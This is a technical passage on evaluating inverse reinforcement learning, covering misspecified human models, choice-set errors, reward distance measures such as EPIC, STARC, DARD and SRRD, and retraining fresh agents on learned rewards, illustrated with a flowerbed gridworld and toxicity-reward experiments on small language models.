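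Assuming too low a β causes the opposite error. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* argues that this is the safer mistake. It proves that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a learner that overestimates β can overfit to mistakes. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains one of the best-fitting answers at any assumed β.

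The advice does not apply to the flowerbed test. A learner that assumes 0.5 when β is really 1 infers a penalty of 8, and its robot takes a 9-step detour that earns 2 less reward than crossing. The opposite error never loses more than 1 on any map where the detour is a whole number of steps. Which mistake is safer depends on the environment and what else the learner knows.

The learner could instead estimate β. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward, so the learner needs some choices whose reward it already knows. Walks on a map without flowers would provide such choices. The survey also describes work that lets β differ between people and between questions. A walker might choose carefully on familiar streets and carelessly elsewhere, so a β estimated on the flowerless map could still be wrong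 beside the flowers.

### How quickly small errors grow

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. In both, they measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the real person's and grows as its predictions get worse.

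The discouraging theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any demonstrator model and any set of recorded actions, one can construct a person whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. This person can differ arbitrarily little from the model in every state and for every reward. Yet the reward learned from those actions has a squared error more than half the largest possible between any two candidate rewards.

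The construction adds a spike of probability at each recorded action, but only if the person has the true reward. The spikes are so narrow that they barely affect the KL divergence. But the learner's data contains only actions at the spikes, which its model doesn't include. Hong and colleagues point out that this requires a person whose odd behaviour matches the data exactly, which is unlikely in practice.

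The encouraging theorem requires both the person's policy and the learner's model to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a parameter rises, it must not become attractive again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average divergence covers only the states the person visits and the true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve as the reward changes. A small c makes the guarantee weak.

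The noisy flowerbed walker shows how weak the theorem's guarantee can be. At the true penalty of 5, the KL divergence between the walker with β = 0.5 and the model with β = 1 is about 0.12. If the learner searches only penalties between 2 and 5, c is about 0.037 and the theorem limits the squared error to 6.5. The actual squared error is 1.5², or 2.25. If the learner searches penalties up to 8, c falls to about 0.0025 and the limit rises to 98, which is larger than any squared error the learner could make. The limit rises this much because nearly every walk is a detour at high penalties, so raising the penalty further hardly changes the behaviour.

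Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid where going up from the centre is best when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They also show that, under the encouraging theorem, the limit on the error grows in proportion to the person's mistake about transition probabilities or discounting, but the multiplier can be huge. For transition probabilities, it includes 1/(1 − γ)², which is 2,500 when γ is 0.98.

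Their experiments were more reassuring than these limits. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could accept a nearby reward of 1 or try for a more distant reward past lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the size of the distant reward, which was 3. In some runs, the researchers gradually made the person underestimate the chance of slipping. In others, they made the person more short-sighted. Small differences between the person's behaviour and the learner's model of it led to small errors in the inferred reward.

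They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged their engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

For the experiment with human data, ten people played a simplified version of Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained one policy to imitate their combined games. This policy often crashed before it had travelled far enough sideways, apparently because people didn't allow properly for gravity. When the researchers blended the human policy into the learner's near-optimal model, the reward error shrank as the human share grew.

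This is encouraging, but the test was favourable. The policy averages ten people's behaviour, so it may hide how much they differed. The researchers also improved the learner's model by mixing in the policy it was meant to predict. Someone building a model of human behaviour has no such policy, and a change that seems realistic could make the model less like the person.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Chan and colleagues, because the two experiments cover different ranges of bias. Hong and colleagues started with no bias and increased it gradually. Chan and colleagues compared a Boltzmann model with people who planned in quite different ways, and scored the learner by log loss, which heavily penalises confidence in a wrong answer.

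Researchers disagree more sharply about errors in the transition probabilities and the discount factor. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate proved that for nearly all demonstrator models, getting either of these wrong removes the guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policies. They presumed that a small mistake would do little harm, but their 2024 paper showed that it can do a great deal. Their results allow any reward function, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a unique set of reward parameters, and in their experiments they infer only a single number. Tests in which the learner infers only one penalty or the position of one landing pad may therefore make IRL look more robust than it is. A tester should repeat those tests with rewards that have many unknown parts.

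People who are still learning need separate treatment because their behaviour changes while it is being recorded. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied two models of such people in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. The first model assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. An observer can then work out the best action, but no method can guarantee an accurate reward function, however long the observer watches. The second assumes that the person's beliefs about the reward become accurate and that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula throughout. The observer can then recover the reward values from how often the person takes each action, given a rule that fixes the overall level of those values. Researchers who test with a simulated beginner should state which model they use, because an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm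 could fail under the first model without having a bug.

### Options the person never considered

A walker who has just moved to the area may not know about the detour. If this walker crosses the flower bed every day, a learner that assumes the walker knows both paths will infer that the walker hardly minds trampling flowers. That inference is unjustified, because the walker didn't know there was another path.

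*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more. A person's choice set is the set of options they choose from. If the person picks something outside the set the learner assumed, the learner can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. The error is harder to handle when the choice is inside the assumed set, as it is with the peanuts.

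They tested these cases in four gridworlds containing lava. The simulated person chose the best path from a random choice set, and the learner updated its beliefs assuming a different one. The scores compare this learner's later performance with that of a learner that knew the right set, so a negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| Did the person have the best path? | Paths the learner assumed | Average regret |
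|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's, plus others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the person's, plus others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large regrets, up to 24.7. That average is imprecise because there were only 24 tests of each kind.

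The worst failures happen when the best path available to the person is the worst one the learner considers. Suppose a walker who wants to avoid flowerbeds knows only two routes, one across a single flowerbed and another across two, and chooses the first. If the learner assumes the alternative was a path with no flowerbeds, it will wrongly infer that the walker likes walking on them.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes this kind of reversal less likely but doesn't always prevent serious errors. In another of their tests, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the learner assumed the person had also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The learner's inferences were badly wrong, with a regret of 0.67, even though its assumed choice set included every path the person had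 considered.

The researchers also proved that mistakes about the choice set cancel out on average if the person would choose the same path from either the real set or the assumed one, and if any two sets are equally likely to occur with their roles swapped. Real omissions are unlikely to be this balanced, because people tend to overlook options for a reason, such as dull packaging. A simulated person should also overlook options for a reason, for example by missing paths that start behind a hedge.

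### Cross the planners with the models

The tester can pair every planner with every demonstrator model to separate the effects of the person's mistakes from those of the learner's assumptions. The grid below shows the penalty the learner infers for the flowerbed in each pairing, using unlimited walks on the original map. The true penalty is always 5, and β is 1 unless the label gives another value.

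| True walker | Learner assumes β = 1 | Learner assumes β = 0.5 | Learner assumes two-step planning | Learner assumes half the detours go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 5 | 8 | 13 | No fit |
| β = 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 11.5 | No fit |
| Plans two steps ahead | −3 | −8 | 5 | −2.3 |
| Notices the detour half the time | 1.9 | 1.8 | 9.9 | 5 |

The 5s on the diagonal come from inverse crimes, and the tester should run these pairs first. If any fails, the program has a bug or the data cannot identify the penalty, and the other results will be hard to interpret. Every learned penalty off the diagonal falls outside the range of 4 to 6 that gives zero regret on all detour lengths. A negative penalty means that, under the learned reward, the walker enjoys trampling flowers.

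The data contradict the learner's model of the walker only in the two cells marked "No fit". There, the learner assumes that the walker misses the detour half the time, but the walker takes it on 82% or 95% of walks. In every other cell, the learner reproduces the walker's choices on this map perfectly, even where it has the values backwards.

More maps can expose some of these errors. A walker who looks only two steps ahead is as likely to take a 6-step detour as a 4-step one, which would not be true of any Boltzmann-rational walker with a flowerbed penalty. The walker who sometimes misses the detour is harder to detect. A learner that fits both β and the penalty can match this walker exactly on the 4-step and 6-step maps, with a β of 0.23 and a penalty of 1.6. On an 8-step map, however, it predicts that the walker will take the detour 27% of the time, when the true rate is 13%.

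A full test needs a larger grid. Its columns should include a learner that estimates β, one that assumes the right bias at the wrong strength, and one that ignores the behaviour and keeps its prior. Its rows should include people with several biases at once and at least one bias that the learner's designers don't know about. Someone else should choose that bias and keep it secret until the designers have frozen the learner. The tester should publish the whole grid, because if a learner does well with most people but infers the opposite of what a few value, an average could hide that failure.

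## Measure the distance between learned and ground-truth rewards

With a single unknown penalty, a tester can compare 3.5 with 5. But most learned rewards assign numbers to thousands of possible steps, so the tester needs one score for their overall distance from the ground truth. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distance measures when the true reward is available, because they don't require training a policy.

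Straight-line (Euclidean) distance is a poor measure of how far a learned reward is from the true one. It squares the difference between the two rewards at every transition, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Skalse and colleagues point out that this distance can be large when two rewards agree on how to rank policies and small when they disagree. Suppose a reward function R, written as a vector, has a Euclidean length of 10. R and 100R rank all policies identically but are 990 apart, while 0.001R and −0.001R rank policies in opposite orders but are only 0.02 apart.

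### Why accuracy on a test set isn't enough

Checking the learned reward on held-out transitions may miss important errors, because an agent that optimises the reward seeks out the places where it is highest, including any where it is high by mistake.

Suppose a reward model scores 10,000 equally common answers to a question. It correctly gives 0 to 9,999 of them, but gives +10 to the last, which deserves −10. The model is right 99.99% of the time and its mean squared error is only 0.04, but an agent that maximises the learned reward will always give the bad answer.

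Keeping the agent close to its original behaviour may not prevent this. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a common penalty for straying, under which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its learned reward. If the exponent is the reward itself, the bad answer's weight grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises from 0.01% to 69%. The paper therefore evaluates a reward model by the true reward that the resulting policy earns.

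*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the same problem as a change in the data. A reward model fitted to the original policy's answers is no longer a consistent estimate once the policy changes, so more data from the original policy would not fix it. Retraining the model with extra weight on answers the current policy favours improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

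A low test error therefore can't guarantee low regret unless the tester also knows how much more often each transition will occur under the optimised policy than in the test data.

### EPIC: remove shaping, then correlate

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which ignores scaling and shaping. A smaller garden shows the calculation. The walker is always either on the path or in the flowers, and at each step chooses which to step onto next. The discount factor is 0.5. The table gives the true reward and two learned ones.

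| Step | True reward | Late charge | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to path | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path to flowers | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Flowers to path | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Flowers to flowers | −4 | −8 | 0 |

The true reward subtracts 4 for every step that lands in the flowers. The late-charge reward subtracts 8 one step later instead, which is equivalent to 4 now after discounting. It is the true reward plus shaping with a potential of 8 in the flowers. The third reward contains a real error because it penalizes entering the flowers but not staying there.

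The correlation between the true reward and the late charge is zero, so correlating the raw numbers would miss that the two are equivalent. EPIC first removes the shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently, and A is a randomly drawn action. The formula adds the discounted average reward for steps out of s′ and subtracts both the average for steps out of s and the discounted average for all steps. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average reward out of s by the same amount, so the changes cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The average out of s′ likewise cancels the potential of s′.

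For the late charge, the average reward is 0 for steps out of the path, −8 for steps out of the flowers and −4 overall, if all states and actions are equally likely. The step from path to flowers becomes

0 + 0.5 × (−8) − 0 − 0.5 × (−4) = −2

In the order of the table, the late charge and the true reward both become 2, −2, 2, −2. The first-step-only reward becomes 1.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards, which ignores their scale, and converts it into a distance:

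D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0 gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. The square root makes D equal to half the straight-line distance between the corrected rewards after each is scaled to length 1. The late charge is at distance 0 from the true reward. The first-step-only reward has a correlation of 0.45 and a distance of 0.53.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret from using an optimal policy for the learned reward is at most

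16K‖R‖₂ / (1 − γ) × D

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K compares the optimal policies with the coverage distribution, meaning the transitions over which the tester calculates the correlation. Neither policy may make any transition more than K times as often as that distribution includes it.

This bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose. For the first-step-only reward, the bound is about 48 even if K has its lowest possible value of 1, although the most any policy can lose in this garden is 8.

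A poor coverage distribution also makes a small distance meaningless. Gleave and colleagues showed this with Mirage, a reward for a maze where an agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert and 0.017 on transitions from random movement. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward. Transitions from a mixture of expert and random movement included the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.40.

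The researchers designed the Mirage reward to make EPIC fail. But for four rewards learned by ordinary methods, EPIC distance predicted performance well, even after the researchers moved the wall. The two rewards closest to the true reward, at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 on random transitions, produced agents that performed about as well as those trained on the true reward. The other two, at 0.57 and 0.78, produced agents that performed much worse.

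### STARC: use the environment's own transitions

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that also ignore S′-redistribution, the changes that leave the average reward for each action the same. Its first step, canonicalisation, replaces all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution with a single representative. One way to do this is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

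c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

In this formula, S′ is drawn from the environment's real transition probabilities. V is the value of each state under R for some fixed policy, such as moving at random.

In the garden, a random walker loses an average of 2 per step under the true reward, so both states have a value of −4. The corrected reward for stepping from path to path is therefore 0 + 4 − 2 = 2. Under the late charge, the path has a value of −4 and the flowers −12, so the corrected reward for stepping from path to flowers is 0 + 4 − 6 = −2. VAL gives the same corrected rewards as EPIC here because the walker can make every step and never slips.

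The second step divides each corrected reward by its length. The true reward becomes 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, and the first-step-only reward becomes 0.67, −0.67, −0.22, 0.22. The third step measures the straight-line distance between the two rewards, which is 1.05. Halving this distance keeps the scale between 0 and 1 and gives 0.53, as before. Other versions of STARC use different corrections or measure length differently.

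Skalse and colleagues proved two guarantees. Let J be the true expected return, and let d be the STARC distance. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d

where U is a constant for the environment and the version of STARC. The guarantee covers any change of policy that the learned reward approves, while Gleave and colleagues' limit covers only optimal policies. The second guarantee is a lower limit of the same form, with a smaller constant: some approved change causes at least that much loss. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

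A policy's return is linear in how often it makes each transition, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of achievable frequencies. The worst possible loss grows with the angle between the directions of the learned and ground-truth rewards. STARC tracks that angle to within constant factors, and any other distance that gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

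Suppose the walker is equally likely to start on the path or in the flowers. The learned first-step-only reward then gives the same return, −2, to always stepping into the flowers and to a certain mixture of better policies. An agent could therefore switch from the mixture to always stepping into the flowers with no change in its learned return, while its true return would fall from −2 to −8, a loss of 75% of the range of true returns between the best and worst policies.

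### Rewards for steps that can't happen

If the flowerbed were so narrow that anyone in it always stepped back onto the path, a step from flowers to flowers would be impossible. A learned reward may still assign that step a number, which EPIC uses but STARC doesn't.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a compromise called the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It corrects each reward using

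R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

with S′ drawn from the states that can follow s, and S″ from those that can follow s′. It then correlates the results as EPIC does. Most of these transitions are possible, but the last term can combine an S′ and an S″ that never follow each other. If s and s′ are both the path, for example, S′ and S″ can both be the flowers.

The table compares two pairs of rewards on the narrow bed. In the first pair, the learned reward matches the true one except that it assigns 8 to the impossible step. In the second, the true reward assigns −4 to entering the flowers, the learned one assigns +4, and both assign 100 to the impossible step. DARD's values assume independent draws and equal weight on the three possible steps.

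| Pair | Ordering of policies | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ only on the impossible step | Same | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Disagree about entering the flowers | Opposite | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 |

The second row illustrates Skalse and colleagues' main criticism of EPIC. EPIC's guarantee depends on the size of the true reward, which the unobtainable 100 inflates, but what matters is how much return the walker could gain or lose. They proved that the EPIC distance can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the loss is as large as the environment allows. They also constructed two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment but have an EPIC distance above zero.

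EPIC deliberately ignores the environment's dynamics, because steps that are impossible during training may become possible later. If the gardener widens the bed again, a robot with the first pair's learned reward will lose 4 on entering the flowers, then gain 8 for every further step there, so it will never leave. STARC also gives a distance of 0.91 on the wide bed, but a tester who had calculated it only on the narrow one would have had no warning of this behavior. Gleave and colleagues add that no distance can give a lower limit on regret that holds in every environment, because if actions have no effect, all policies earn the same, however different the rewards are.

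EPIC's warning is useful only if the learned reward is meaningful for impossible steps. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learner has never seen anything similar, so its reward for that step is arbitrary. They tested this on a simulated robot arm, using one reward fitted directly to reward labels and another learned from comparisons. Agents trained on these rewards earned average returns of 82 and 33, respectively. On transitions from random movement, EPIC nevertheless placed the worse reward slightly closer to the ground truth, at 0.165 against 0.182 for the better one. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one, and still did so when it used a learned model of the arm's movements.

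Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD is poorly suited to environments where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny time steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the result. Skalse and colleagues note that DARD has no proven limit on regret, and that its correction might change how a reward orders policies.

### How well each distance predicts regret

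Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures of the distance between rewards, including regret itself, on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other.

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, straight-line lengths | 0.856 |
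| STARC with VAL, sums of absolute values | 0.873 |

VAL beat EPIC's correction in 40 of 42 combinations with other choices. Those choices also matter, since one mismatched pair of length measures cut the correlation for EPIC's correction from 0.778 to 0.052. The random MDPs kept the same dynamics throughout, which favours STARC over a distance meant to remain valid when the dynamics change.

In larger environments, the tester has to estimate STARC from samples, and the estimates can be far too high. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others, using a scale without the halving. A shaped copy, whose real distance is 0, scored 0.90. A reward with a second, less valuable target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38, and the exact negative of the true reward 1.71. These estimates are in the right order but are unsuitable for an absolute threshold. The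 researchers think they are too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

### When the data contain few transitions

EPIC and DARD also become less reliable when the tester has rewards for only a small sample of transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In an example with eight states, they shaped the same reward in 1,000 random ways. EPIC always gave one chosen transition the same corrected value when every transition was available. The values had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

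Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds four more averages to the correction, arranged to cancel the remaining shaping. These averages come mainly from sequences of transitions that the data are likely to contain. The ratio of leftover shaping to the largest possible corrected reward is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. These limits assume that the data include almost all of the steps that follow the environment's ordinary course.

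Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from. Across 28 combinations of environment and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. They didn't test STARC, arguing that calculating its value functions can take as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison is supposed to avoid. This objection is serious for a large environment but not for a small gridworld, where a computer can calculate the values exactly.

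### Choose a measure

STARC is usually the best default in simulation, because calculating it requires the transition probabilities, and the tester wrote them. The tester should take these probabilities from the environment where an agent will use the reward, not the one where the learner inferred it. Skalse and Abate's results on transfer mean that a distance of 0 in one environment doesn't guarantee a small distance in the other.

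| What the tester knows about the dynamics | Measure |
|---|---|
| Known and fixed | STARC, calculated exactly if the environment is small |
| Unknown, but the tester can run the environment | STARC with VAL, estimated from samples |
| Unknown, with only a sparse record of transitions | SRRD |
| Due to change in known ways | STARC in each new environment, reporting the largest distance |
| Due to change in unknown ways | EPIC with broad coverage, as a warning of possible trouble |

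These distances may be stricter than necessary if an agent will only carry out its best plan in one environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues arrange measures by strength. The weakest tests only whether the best action under the learned reward earns as much true reward as the best action available. A stronger one compares the Boltzmann-rational policies that the two rewards produce, and the strongest compares the reward values.

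A distance measure designed for one use may not be symmetric, so swapping the learned and true rewards can change the result. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) includes an example based on optimal policies. The original flowerbed map also shows this asymmetry. A robot with a learned penalty of exactly 2 may trample the flowers, but one with the true penalty of 5 takes the detour, which is optimal under both rewards. The tester needs to measure how much true reward a robot loses by optimizing the learned reward.

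### Set the threshold from an acceptable loss

No distance is small enough for every purpose. The tester should first decide how much true return the person could afford to lose, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. STARC's guarantee then gives a threshold:

threshold = acceptable share / U

In the garden with the wide bed, U is 2 for the true reward, so the worst loss, as a share of the range, is at most twice the distance. The distance is the sine of half the angle θ between the corrected rewards. If θ is 90° or less, the worst loss is at most sin θ, which is never more than 2 sin(θ/2). At wider angles, the distance is above 0.7, so twice the distance is more than 1, and the loss can't exceed the whole range. If the acceptable loss is 10%, the distance must be no more than 0.05. The first-step-only reward has a distance of 0.53, far above that limit.

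In a larger environment, the value of U from the general proof is likely to be too high to be useful. The proof multiplies several worst-case constants, one of which contains 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when the discount factor is 0.99. The tester can instead find a threshold by experiment:

1. Make many wrong versions of the ground-truth reward. Change the weights, leave out a value, reverse a sign, and add Mirage-like errors in places that agents rarely visit.
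2. Measure each version's distance from the truth and its regret in the development environments.
3. Set the threshold below the smallest distance at which any version exceeds the acceptable loss.
4. Check it on a new set of wrong versions, then fix it before scoring the learner.

This threshold covers only the kinds of error the tester thought to include, so the tester should still train new agents on the learned reward. The tester should also include a shaped copy of the true reward in the check, using the same sampling method and number of samples as for the learner. If that copy scores 0.90, as it did on the robot arm, a threshold of 0.05 would fail even a learner that had recovered the reward perfectly.

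## Train new agents on the learned reward

The most direct way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and measure how much ground-truth reward the agent earns. The agent has to be new because many IRL methods train an agent while they learn the reward, and that agent can behave well even when the reward is wrong.

### Freeze the reward and start again

McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call the new agent a relearner and the agent trained alongside the reward a sampler. They freeze the learned reward, train a relearner on it from scratch, and score the relearner under the ground-truth reward. Adding control agents and changed dynamics gives a fuller procedure:

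1. Freeze the learned reward, along with any running averages that rescale it.
2. Train several relearners in the original environment, each with a different random seed.
3. Train the same number of control agents there on the ground-truth reward, with the same algorithm and the same amount of training.
4. Calculate every agent's return under both rewards. The ground-truth return is the score, and the learned return helps to explain it.
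5. Change the dynamics, for example by moving walls or making the floor slippery, and train new relearners and new controls there.

The original environment comes first because a relearner that fails there will give little information about transfer. Success there doesn't show that the learned reward transfers, though, because a learned flowerbed penalty of 3 causes regret on the map with a 6-step detour but not on the original map.

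The tester should train new agents on each changed map (chosen as described under held-out environments) instead of reusing the old ones. An agent trained only on the original map may repeat its old route, so its score would partly measure habit. IRL researchers have used this kind of test for years. McKinney and colleagues cite 2018 work in which Fu and colleagues transferred rewards from adversarial IRL to new agents and environments.

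### How the original agent can hide a bad reward

A program that learns a reward while training a sampler usually alternates between the two. The sampler acts, the program updates the reward using the new data, and the sampler trains on the updated reward. The sampler's final behaviour therefore depends on many earlier versions of the reward, but the tester keeps only the last version.

Suppose early versions of the learned reward teach a robot to take the detour around the flowerbed. Nearly all the new data then come from detours, so nothing corrects mistakes about the rest of the garden. The final version wrongly gives 2 for each time step spent in a corner behind the shed. The sampler never finds the corner because it already has a good route and rarely explores. A relearner finds it because it starts by moving at random. In a 12-step episode, it takes three steps to get there and stands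 still for nine, for a learned return of −3 + 18 = 15, compared with 6 for the detour. If the true reward for standing still is 0, the relearner's true return is −3.

McKinney and colleagues showed this kind of failure with rewards learned from preferences rather than demonstrations. A simulated judge compared pairs of short clips of the sampler's behaviour and chose between them using the Boltzmann formula. The same problem could affect any method whose data depend on what its own agent does, though their results don't measure how often IRL fails.

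Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward and loses some for large movements. The judge always made 2,000 comparisons, while the sampler's training varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Training the samplers for longer improved them but made the relearners worse. A tester who looked only at the samplers would have chosen the setting that produced the worst relearners.

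The researchers' proposed explanation is that a well-trained sampler produces too few examples of bad running. Clips from an 8-million-step run were concentrated at high rewards, while those from a 1-million-step run covered the range more evenly. A reward model trained mostly on good running may overfit to it and give poor guidance to a new agent that can't yet run. The experiment changed the mix of clips only indirectly, by varying how long the sampler trained, so it supports this explanation without proving it. A more direct test would keep the sampler's training at 8 million steps and replace some of its later clips with early ones.

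The effect did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid, where the relearners still did well even though more training eventually increased the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round or fails to explore at all, which makes a gradual decline unlikely. A tester who runs relearners only in tiny gridworlds could therefore miss the failure.

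In another grid, the relearners' performance depended heavily on the design of the reward model. The grid had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. Samplers mostly stayed in that room, so the program had little data from the outer room, and its neural network mistakenly gave some of the outer squares high rewards. When the learned reward came from a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When it was the average of five networks, each trained on a different resample of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about equally well in both cases.

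Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a network's errors on unseen squares have a standard deviation of 5, and an error above 11 makes a square more attractive than the inner room. With one network, this happens on about 1.4% of squares, or roughly three in an outer room of 200. With five independent networks, the standard deviation of the average falls to 2.2, and the chance per square falls below one in a million. Real networks trained on similar data share some of their errors, and averaging cannot remove those shared errors. McKinney and colleagues caution that what helped in these small experiments may not help in larger ones.

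### What task scores and rankings leave untested

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* presents LFIRL, a method that trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, uses that policy to estimate the value of each action, and then works out a reward that would produce those values. LFIRL learns the reward without training a sampler on it. To test the reward, the researchers trained a new agent on it and scored the agent in the original environment.

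In three mazes of increasing size, the new agents succeeded 98%, 39% and 31% of the time. On a sample of states and actions, the correlations between the learned and true rewards were 0.83, 0.76 and 0.84. The correlation was about as high in the largest maze as in the smallest, although the success rate fell by two-thirds. The largest maze may be harder to learn, the learned reward may have had errors that the sample missed, or small errors may matter more on a long route. Training agents on the true reward would help distinguish these explanations, but the maze results compare LFIRL only with other IRL methods.

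The results for three simulated robots are easier to interpret because they include the expert's return. The version of LFIRL with the simplest assumptions about the expert reached 90% of that return for a swimmer, 84% for a two-legged walker and 83% for a hopper. An expert's score shows what is possible, but it is a fair control only if the expert and the relearner used the same algorithm and had the same amount of training.

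A success rate can also leave out part of what a person values. If the flowerbed test counted only arrivals at the goal, a robot that trampled the flowers could still get a perfect score. The ground-truth return includes the penalty for trampling them, so the tester should report it alongside any simpler score.

For a block-pushing task and a robot hand holding a pen, the researchers tested whether the learned reward could sort good recorded trajectories from bad ones. This takes much less computation than training an agent, but it checks the reward only on differences that appear in the recordings. Given 100 detours and 100 flowerbed crossings from the original map, any learned penalty above 2 classifies all 200 walks correctly. The test would also miss a false reward behind the shed, because none of the recorded walks go there.

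### Language models trained on a known reward

When the demonstrator is a language model, researchers train it on a known reward model and then try to recover that reward from its answers. In these tests, the new agents trained on the recovered reward start from an existing base model instead of random weights.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two small language models trained to write less toxic text. The table shows the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts. For models trained on a reward, the figure is an average over repeated runs.

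| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None on a toxicity reward | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Ground-truth reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Good recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Poor recovered reward | 16.5% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the good recovered reward worked about as well as the ground-truth reward. The result for the larger model is less informative, because even the ground-truth reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points. A recovered reward could match that reduction without being very accurate.

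The researchers also found that different rewards can do equally well on the same test. They saved a version of the smaller model's recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight versions were similarly good at separating toxic from non-toxic text, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

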